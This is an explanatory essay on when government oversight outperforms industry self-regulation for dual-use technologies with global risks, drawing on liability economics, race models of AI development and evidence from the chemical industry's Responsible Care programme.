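# When state oversight works better than industry self-regulation for dual-use technologies with global risks

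## What do state oversight and self-regulation mean here?

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or products can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but German troops also released it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915. Sometimes the firms or scientists who do such work have decided for themselves how much of it goes ahead and under what precautions. Sometimes governments have decided for them, and most often the two have shared the decision. People have long disagreed about which of them does better, and rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the dispute.

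The University of Wolverhampton's *Dual Use*, a guidance page for academics, gives two narrower senses of "dual-use". In export control, it covers goods, software and know-how with both civil and military applications. In research ethics, it covers well-meant work that a third party could use maliciously. The research sense matters more in biology and AI, where the dangerous thing is often a method rather than an object, and where the person who does the harm may never have met the researchers. The Conversation's *Defining dual-use research* describes a scientific meeting whose participants considered limiting the spread of such findings through security classification, export controls and scientists' own restraint, but reached no firm conclusion.

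Some of these technologies also pose global risks, meaning that the possible harm crosses borders and falls mostly on people who had no say in the activity. A virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country can kill people in others, who have no vote in the government that inspects the laboratory. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, no governmental institution exists that could govern the use of some shared resources, such as ocean fisheries and the atmosphere.

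In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. A factory that empties its waste into a river imposes a harmful externality on the towns downstream. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a vaccinated person protects their neighbours. Harmful externalities give firms a reason to spend too little on safety, and arguments for state action usually start with this problem.

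A free rider is a firm or country that benefits from others' restraint without doing its share. If most makers of a hazardous chemical pay for better valves and public anger at the industry dies down, a maker that bought none benefits too. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) lists free riders among the common problems of industry codes, because a business that stays outside a code saves the cost of compliance and still profits if the code keeps formal regulation away. Countries can also free ride, for instance by burning coal while their neighbours cut back.

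Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. If an inspectorate's senior staff expect their next jobs to be at the plants they inspect, they have a motive to be lenient. Capture can affect both state regulators and industry bodies, so it is not an argument against only one of them. McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) reviewed about a hundred sources for the British government in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*. They note that capture is not unique to self-regulation and is well documented in financial regulation. The OECD warns of the same danger when a self-regulatory body is too close to its members.

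### From a firm's own policy to a treaty

Self-regulation means that firms set and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body, and that these rules have no legal force. State oversight means that a public authority sets the rules and has the power to demand information, inspect, punish or stop an activity. *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences, and distinguishes self-regulation only by who the regulator is. A trade association's rules can therefore be stricter than a ministry's.

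Coglianese adds that the body that writes a rule usually also enforces it. With hazardous technologies, different bodies often do these jobs, so it helps to ask separately who writes the rule, who checks compliance and who can punish violations. Toy safety in the United States is a simple example. The OECD recounts that the Toy Industry Association developed a safety standard in 1976, and that the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission made its successor mandatory in 2012. A committee that includes industry still revises the text, but the state now has the power to punish violations.

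A firm's own policy involves the state least. Managers write it, their staff check compliance, and the only penalties are those the firm imposes on itself and any response from customers or employees who learn of a breach. Several AI companies' safety frameworks began this way. California's SB 53 of 2025 now requires certain developers to publish their frameworks and report specified critical safety incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The firm still decides what the framework contains. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) discusses this kind of law as "meta-regulation", in which the state induces firms to write their own internal rules.

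An industry code binds the members of the trade association that writes it. The association may check compliance itself, hire an inspector or leave compliance unchecked. Members who break the code can be expelled, lose a quality label or lose business. Losing business can be a severe penalty. In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Stephen Maurer credits private initiatives with a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide, and finds that they work because big customers refuse suppliers that do not comply. He also thinks that such schemes only seem to work where customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins, which excludes many industries. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, observes that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but cannot reach a provider that never joined, or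 someone who modifies a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download.

Industry codes rarely operate without some state involvement. McEntaggart and colleagues report that the threat of legislation, which scholars call the "shadow of authority", can push firms to start a scheme or tighten one. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed rules against unexpectedly large mobile phone bills. When the wireless industry revised its own code, the commission put its proposal on hold and reserved the right to return to it. The revised code is formally self-regulation, but it is doubtful that the industry would have revised it without the proposal.

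Under liability law, legislatures and judges set the standard, which is often no more precise than a duty to take reasonable care. After the damage is done, victims and their lawyers check whether the firm met that standard, and a court orders the firm to pay if it did not. With insurance, some of the checking and penalties come earlier, because an insurer that will have to pay the claim has reason to inspect the plant first, charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Liability deters a firm less if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, even if it could cause $50 billion of damage.

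In a third-party audit, a body other than the firm or the regulator examines the firm's practices. It judges them against criteria that may come from the firm, a standards body or the law. The auditor can usually sanction the firm only by issuing an unfavourable report, which customers, insurers or officials may or may not act on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors of leading AI developers deep access to non-public information, and grades audits in four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper judges the upper two levels not yet feasible and presents auditing as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

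Lawmakers have so far required outside checks on AI less often than self-checks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall in both groups because they let the firm choose. California has instead regulated the auditors. Two laws of September 2026, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, do not require developers to buy an audit. But from January 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register and may not assign a person who held material responsibility for the audited matter at the audited firm within the past twelve months.

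Under supervised self-regulation, private bodies write rules or inspect, while a public regulator oversees them and can intervene. Policy documents often call this co-regulation, which OECD (2002) describes as a regulatory role that government and industry share. A developed example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to its leaflet *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), FINRA writes rules for more than 3,250 member firms, examines them, orders them to compensate investors and removes offenders from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews and approves those rules and regularly examines FINRA, and the Government Accountability Office must review the commission's oversight every three years. The leaflet is good evidence of who holds these powers, but because FINRA is explaining its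 own merits, it is poor evidence that the system works.

In ordinary state regulation, an agency writes the rules, sends inspectors and fines offenders, but firms may operate without asking first. Under licensing, an activity may not start, or a product may not reach the market, without official approval. The state sets the conditions, checks the application and can withdraw the licence. This shifts the burden to the firm, which has to satisfy the regulator before anything has gone wrong, and a slow regulator delays safe products along with dangerous ones. Licensing is easiest where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input such as enriched uranium that few suppliers control and that officials can use to monitor or limit an activity. The United Kingdom similarly requires exporters of controlled dual-use items to have a licence.

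State ownership removes the private firm. The government writes the rules and runs the plant, and it also checks and punishes itself unless it sets up an inspectorate that is independent in practice. No shareholder profits from cutting corners, but ministers may still cut them for the sake of output, secrecy or prestige.

Treaties come last in the range because they bind governments. States negotiate the rule, and each must then impose it at home through one of the arrangements above. National agencies check compliance, sometimes alongside international inspectors. In nuclear governance, "safeguards" are the accounting and inspections used to check whether civilian material has been diverted to weapons. Punishing violations is left to other states, which can act through trade measures, sanctions or the United Nations Security Council. A state that dislikes a treaty can usually decline to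 join it.

### What counts as better

A reasonable measure of an arrangement is the expected harm it prevents, minus the benefits people lose because of it and the cost of running it. Let *H* be expected harm (the probability of each possible harm times its size, added up), *L* the benefits lost through delay, abandoned products and blocked research, and *C* the cost of control, which includes firms' paperwork as well as regulators' salaries. Arrangement A does better than arrangement B when

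(*H*<sub>B</sub> − *H*<sub>A</sub>) > (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>) + (*C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub>).

In a hypothetical case, an industry code leaves a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 billion, an expected annual loss of $200 million. A licensing agency that halves the chance cuts the expected loss by $100 million a year. If licensing also holds back products worth $60 million a year and costs $30 million a year more to run than the code, it is better than the code by $10 million a year. If the agency is short of staff and lowers the chance only to 1.5 percent, it cuts the expected loss by just $50 million at the same cost. The code is then better by $40 million a year because the agency is less effective, not because the code has improved.

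The comparison has to be between the regulator and the industry body that a country would actually get. The economist Harold Demsetz made the general point in a 1969 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal one and concluding from the gap that the existing one is inefficient. A market failure in theory does not show that real legislators and officials, who have interests of their own, would do better. Likewise, an agency's blunders do not show that real firms would have behaved well without it. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that even Demsetz's own famous article on property rights, published two years before the essay, is a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

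For AI, the state oversight that actually exists is often limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and a regulator that never learns of accidents can do little to reduce *H*. The figure could be too low, because public information may miss what governments do quietly.

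The measure still has two problems. Nobody knows the probabilities of disasters that have never happened, so two honest analysts can reach opposite verdicts from different guesses. A total over everyone also doesn't show who bears the losses. When the stakes are global, harm has to count wherever it falls, but a national government answers mainly to its own citizens and a firm mainly to its owners, so neither has much reason to count all of it.

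### Six fields of evidence

Most of the relevant experience comes from six fields. Climate and ozone fit the term "dual-use" only loosely, because coal and refrigerant gases do damage even when nobody misuses them. They belong with the others because the benefit goes to producers and users while the harm spreads across the world. In the last row, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its possible harms range from fraud to what the World Internet Conference classes as catastrophic risks, with consequences that are widespread and difficult to reverse. The conference considers the conditions that could trigger those risks insufficiently understood.

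| Field | Who gains | Who bears the harm | Can the harm be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Manufacturers and the buyers of their products | Workers, neighbours of plants, targets of chemical weapons | Deaths and injuries no; polluted land partly, at high cost |
| Nuclear technology | Utilities, electricity users, patients, armed states | People downwind of an accident, targets of weapons, later generations | Contamination fades over decades or far longer; states can dismantle weapons but not the knowledge |
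| Climate | Producers and users of fossil fuels | Everyone, poor countries and later generations most | Mostly not within centuries |
| Ozone | Makers and users of refrigerants, aerosols and foams | People everywhere, through stronger ultraviolet light | Largely, over several decades once emissions stop |
| Biology | Patients, farmers, researchers, biotech firms | Anyone a released pathogen reaches | Some outbreaks can be contained; a published method cannot be recalled |
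| Frontier AI | Developers, investors, users | Victims of misuse or malfunction, including people who never used the system | Varies; a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded copies |

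## When do a firm's own incentives fall short?

A firm that could cause a disaster has some reason to prevent one even without inspections, because an accident can destroy its plant and drive away its customers, and courts may make it compensate the victims. But the firm weighs the cost of a precaution against its own losses, which may be a small part of the total harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It spares society $5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a firm that can lose at most $50 billion avoids an expected loss of only $0.25 billion, so it declines to buy the safeguard, even if its managers know the odds exactly. The firm would need to have more than $200 billion at stake for the safeguard to be worth buying.

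Requiring the safeguard brings society a net gain of $4 billion. But if the regulator misjudges the technology and demands an $8 billion measure with the same effect, society ends up $3 billion worse off than if the regulator had left the firm alone.

### Liability or regulation?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

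Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm understands the risk best. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in the backyard, who knows the danger to the neighbour's garage better than any official could. Officials may know more when assessing a danger takes medical or ecological expertise, as with many pollutants. With dual-use technologies, the firm often knows more about its own equipment, while the state may know more, through its intelligence services, about who is trying to get hold of it.

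A firm has too little incentive to prevent harm that it would be unable to pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Because the company can lose no more than its assets, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

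The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which frees a firm from liability if it took proper care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so a safeguard only makes payment less likely. Suppose courts in the $1,000 billion example counted the safeguard as proper care. Buying it would then eliminate a firm's 1 percent chance of losing everything, rather than halve it. The safeguard would be worth buying for any firm with more than $100 billion at stake, but still not for the $50 billion firm.

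Insurance can restore some of the incentive, but a firm that could not pay for all the harm has little reason to buy full cover. If someone with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. Full cover also gives a company less reason to take precautions that insurers can't easily check. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has installed a particular device, but it is harder to tell how well the company trains its operators.

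Governments can respond by requiring firms to carry insurance or by making their financiers share liability. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares such schemes with a regulator that industry may capture. Either can work better, depending on factors such as the size of the damage, the cost of precautions and how far capture biases the regulator. These schemes help less with the largest disasters, because the harm can exceed the insurer's or bank's assets as well as the firm's.

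Firms have less incentive to prevent harm when their victims are unlikely to sue. A lung cancer could come from the patient's workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes, and it may appear decades after the exposure, so the patient may not be able to show who caused it. Other harms are spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. If only one offender in four has to pay, courts can in principle restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm, using the formula in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008). Higher awards do not help when a firm cannot afford to pay for the harm even once.

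Liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But Shavell cites estimates that when accidents reach the courts, the legal process consumes a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. These costs can determine whether liability or regulation is better for a risk like falling trees, but they are small compared with a possible loss of $1 trillion. An inspectorate that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of such a loss by 0.01 percentage points.

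Shavell's companion paper combines knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in one model. Let *x* be a firm's spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm that an accident would do. Society wants to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A firm with assets *y*, whose victims would sue with probability *q*, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

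where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm spends too little whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. Still, firms that could do more harm spend more, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets. The regulator in the model cannot see how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard suits the average firm but is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

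Shavell finds that it is generally best to require every firm both to meet a standard and to pay for any harm it does. Because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms above the standard, the regulator can set it lower and spare the safer firms some needless expense. In Shavell's example, firms could do from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting without lawsuits would require each to spend $86.12 on care.

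| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better method if the state uses only one | Best standard if it uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, liability is too weak to make any of them do more than the standard requires. For global risks, this exception may matter more than the general result. A firm that could pay for only a twentieth of a disaster, as in the $1,000 billion example, probably falls under it. Lawsuits can still make that firm careful about smaller accidents.

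Shavell then extends the model to a regulator that has information about the danger that firms lack. Regulation does better than liability if the danger is much greater than firms believe, but if it is much smaller, firms' exaggerated fear of lawsuits makes them careful enough without a standard.

### What competition adds

A firm may also neglect safety because its rivals do. In the table, two hypothetical firms, A and B, each choose to be careful or careless. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

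| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A is careless** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A firm earns 1 more by being careless, whatever its rival does. It earns 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival is careless. Both firms therefore choose carelessness and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 4 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

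A penalty of 2 for carelessness reduces the careless firm's profit to 3 against a careful rival and to 0 against a careless one. Care is now more profitable in both cases, earning 4 instead of 3 and 1 instead of 0. Both firms therefore take care and earn 4 each, which is more than they earned without the penalty, and neither has to pay it. An industry in this position has good reason to ask for regulation. The public may want still more care, since the table doesn't include the public's own losses.

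A penalty has to be likely as well as large. A fine of 2 works here only if the regulator catches more than half of careless firms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market penalty, in which nobody adopts the product of a developer found to have disregarded safety, so it earns nothing. Applied to the table above, with the rival's profits unchanged, this penalty makes care the better choice against a careful rival if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent, and against a careless rival if it is above 50 percent. Between those figures, each firm will be careful only if it expects the other to be.

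Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability that chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

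*s* = *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both take every precaution. Teams also have less reason to skimp on precautions when *μ* is high, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

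*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) highlights the assumption that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, including the one that caused it. Unlike the $50 billion firm, which neglected safety because most of the harm fell on others, these firms would lose everything in a disaster. They still neglect safety because they would also lose if a rival succeeded.

Later work has questioned how far this result extends. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but a setback harms only the developer that suffers it. Care can then be a competitive advantage, since a careful firm may still be in the race after a reckless one has lost its gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that everyone suffers, and argues that its size then deters nobody. A firm that expects its rival to launch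 an equally dangerous system faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. If the firm instead expects its rival to slow down too, holding back lowers the total risk, and the size of the catastrophe affects its choice again.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint could be in a competitor's own interest, and a regulator would have less to correct. The dispute is partly about facts nobody knows yet, such as how large the winner's advantage would be and how long it would last.

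In a 2026 model summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more competitors share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams usually add danger.

The models give opposite results on secrecy. In the 2013 model, if two teams with full enmity learn their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to two-thirds. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. The difference probably comes from timing. Teams in the 2013 model choose once, and a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly and need to see that their rival is still holding back. Requiring developers to disclose their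 progress could therefore make a long contest safer but its last stretch more dangerous. Disclosing safety practices does not carry the same danger in the 2013 model, where the harmful information is about capability.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that high risk rules out perpetual racing, which suggests that fear of disaster can restrain competitors. A firm's position in the race may matter too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that trailing competitors leads to unsafe development. If real firms behave the same way, a regulator should watch the laggards at least as closely as the leader.

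### Charges or hard limits?

A state that decides to act can put a price on a dangerous activity or limit its amount. A charge equal to the expected harm would, in principle, solve the problem of a firm that could never pay for a disaster. In the $1,000 billion example, the firm would owe $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it, so it would spend $1 billion on the safeguard to save $5 billion. But officials have to set the charge before any accident, so they must estimate both the probability and the harm. Shavell notes that courts awarding damages can wait to see what the harm was.

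Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared charges with limits when officials are unsure what it will cost firms to cut back. His result is

Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2(*C*″)²).

- Δ is the expected net benefit of the charge minus that of the limit. The charge is better if Δ is positive, and the limit is better if Δ is negative.
- *σ*² is the variance of officials' error about firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting back by one more unit.
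- *C*″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises as firms cut back further. It is positive.
- *B*″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit to society changes as firms cut back further. It is zero or negative, because the first cuts usually do the most good.

The formula assumes that marginal costs and benefits are roughly straight lines and that errors about one are unrelated to errors about the other. Its sign depends only on whether *C*″ is larger than the size of *B*″. If *σ*² is 16, *C*″ is 2 and *B*″ is −1, then Δ is 2 and the charge is better. If *B*″ is −10 instead, Δ is −16 and the limit is much better. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but does not change which option is better.

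A charge on pollution fixes what firms pay per unit but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. Suppose the fish in a lake die if firms release more than 100 tonnes of waste a year. Officials set a charge that they expect to cut the waste to 95 tonnes. If cleaning costs more than they expected, firms pay the charge instead and release 110 tonnes, which kills the fish. Under a limit of 95 tonnes, the same mistake costs the firms money but the fish survive. Far from any threshold, where one more tonne does little extra damage, a strict limit could force firms to spend heavily for almost no benefit.

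The formula assumes linear relationships, so it fits less well when there is a sudden threshold, but its reasoning still applies and explains why states put hard limits on the most dangerous materials. Few people would let a firm keep enough enriched uranium for a bomb, even if it paid a fee. But limits require a quantity that inspectors can count, and a margin of safety when nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies.

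### Why firms sometimes restrain themselves

One argument for self-regulation is that it could avoid waste like the regulator's $8 billion measure. The firm's engineers would probably have known that a $1 billion safeguard gave the same protection. If the firm had a reason other than regulation to buy that safeguard, the public would be just as well protected for $7 billion less.

A shared reputation can give each firm a stake in its rivals' safety. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that outsiders can rarely tell clean firms from dirty ones and so tend to blame the whole industry. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the share prices of other chemical firms fell too. But an industry's reputation is also a commons, which firms can use without helping to maintain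 it, so it attracts free riders.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that some communities protect a commons without a state, though many economists have concluded that only a state can do so. Lenox takes from her work the case of New England lobster fishers, who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. At the medieval Champagne fairs, traders appointed their own court, which expelled those who broke agreements. Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, whom Lenox also cites, place more weight on shared norms, which can lead members to want what is good for the group.

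Small groups that deal with each other repeatedly have an advantage here. Suppose that the two firms in the table meet every year, and that each stays careful until the other is careless, after which it is careless for good. A firm that cheats earns 5 in the first year and 2 in every later year, instead of a steady 4. Let *δ* be the value that it puts on a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar now. Staying careful pays if

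4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3. Most firms are more patient than that, so the two can keep each other careful without a regulator. If the rival needs two years to notice the cheating, *δ* has to be at least 0.58, and every further delay raises the requirement. The arrangement also fails when one victory would settle the contest, because a firm that expects to leave its rivals behind for good has no reason to fear what they do next year.

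Modern firms have weaker ways to punish each other than lobster fishers do. As Lenox points out, they may not destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law forbids them to boycott a competitor together. A firm that dislikes the rules can leave the association. The threat of expulsion works only if customers, insurers or courts value membership. If they value it and the association doesn't check its members, careless firms gain by joining to hide their poor performance. This happened in the early years of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme.

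Fear of a new law can sustain a self-regulation scheme despite these weaknesses. For example, the American wireless industry revised its billing code while a federal proposal was pending. Lenox reports that Segerson and Dawson found some firms will pay for a scheme and tolerate free riders, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or public pressure that would follow if the scheme collapsed.

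*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how firms cut pollution voluntarily to forestall a law. After the firms choose how much to cut, consumers decide whether to bear the cost of organising a campaign. If they do, both sides lobby, and the state decides how much more the firms must cut. Firms forestall a law only if the cost of organising lies in a middle range. If it is very high, there is no threat and the firms do nothing. If it is very low, keeping consumers satisfied may be too expensive, and the firms wait for the law.

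American data fit the model reasonably well. Firms voluntarily cut their releases of seventeen unregulated toxic chemicals by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and releases were lower in states with more conservation group members per head. But from 1987 the federal government required firms to disclose their releases, and Maxwell and colleagues tentatively suggest that disclosure strengthened the threat of regulation in most states.

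When firms forestall a law by acting voluntarily, both they and consumers can be better off. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4, for a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily do something worth 7, consumers don't campaign and are better off by 1, while the firms avoid the stricter law and the expense of fighting it. For such cases, Maxwell and colleagues suggest that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate their voluntary cuts. They also warn that publicly funding consumer campaigns could backfire by making the law too expensive for firms to forestall.

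The public loses if a voluntary measure weakens the public's ability to get a law. Suppose instead that the firms do something worth only 3, but legislators conclude that the problem is nearly solved. A campaign that costs 4 would now raise the total benefit from 3 to only 5, so consumers do not start one and end up with 3 instead of the 6 they could have had. Maxwell and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming that firms' voluntary cuts always raise the final level of protection that a campaign would achieve. They also assume that firms cannot undo the cuts, for example because they have built cleaner technology into the plant. A promise protects the public much less if the firm can drop it once legislators have turned to other issues.

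Even a bargain that benefits both sides can leave too much pollution. Lobbying in the model produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and self-regulation may fall even further short of that. In the model, everyone harmed by the pollution can also join the campaign for a law. But when the possible harm is global, many of the people at risk live abroad and cannot threaten the firms with a law. Their own governments may prefer to wait for other countries to take on the burden of restraint. A voluntary measure that satisfies voters at home could then prevent a law that would also have protected people abroad.

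## What have voluntary safety programmes achieved without penalties?

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-measured case of self-regulation without penalties. Researchers can compare toxic releases from members' and non-members' plants because the federal disclosure rule of 1987 covers both.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in response to the Bhopal disaster and the industry's declining reputation. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, to take part. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

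### What members promised

Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport and the handling of products by customers. They specified practices rather than results. The pollution code, for instance, included "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

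Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to verify it. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for that reason.

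There were still reasons to think the programme might work. Executives met regularly and could embarrass a laggard in front of its peers. Firms could learn from each other how to cut waste cheaply, and managers might come to see their neighbours' safety as part of the job. But membership could also protect careless firms, even in court, where a firm sued after an accident could cite the codes as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, already identified collective-action problems among the programme's weaknesses.

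### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic chemical counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

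The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than predicted. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The table gives the difference in yearly improvement, and negative numbers mean that members improved more slowly. For scale, the standard deviation of firms' scores was 0.8. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

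| Compared | Method | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Ordinary regression | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Firms | Fixed effects | −0.070 | −0.148 to 0.008 |
| Plants | Ordinary regression | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants | Fixed effects | −0.009 | −0.050 to 0.032 |

The ordinary regressions adjust for differences that the researchers could measure, such as size, but members may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as the age of their equipment. Fixed effects address this by comparing each firm or plant's years inside the programme with its own years outside. A firm that belonged throughout provides no such comparison, so the estimate rests on the few that joined or left, which makes the ranges much wider. The firm-level estimate grows but is too imprecise to rule out zero, while the plant-level estimate shrinks almost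 to zero.

King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members account for most of the acceleration. Their average yearly cut was about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than in 1987–1989, while members' was less than 2 points larger. This may be because the programme turned public attention towards the firms outside it, or because members reported their emissions more honestly at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

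Firms' reasons for joining can also bias a simple comparison. It would make the programme look worse than it was if the firms that found it hardest to clean up were the keenest to join, and better if the firms that joined were going to clean up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes it worthwhile for Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the programme works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall.

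In a draft that covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership had no significant average effect on toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Their 95 percent range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. When they let the effect vary over time, members' plants did 7 to 9 percent worse on this measure. The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year at the time, so the estimated increase equals about four years of reductions.

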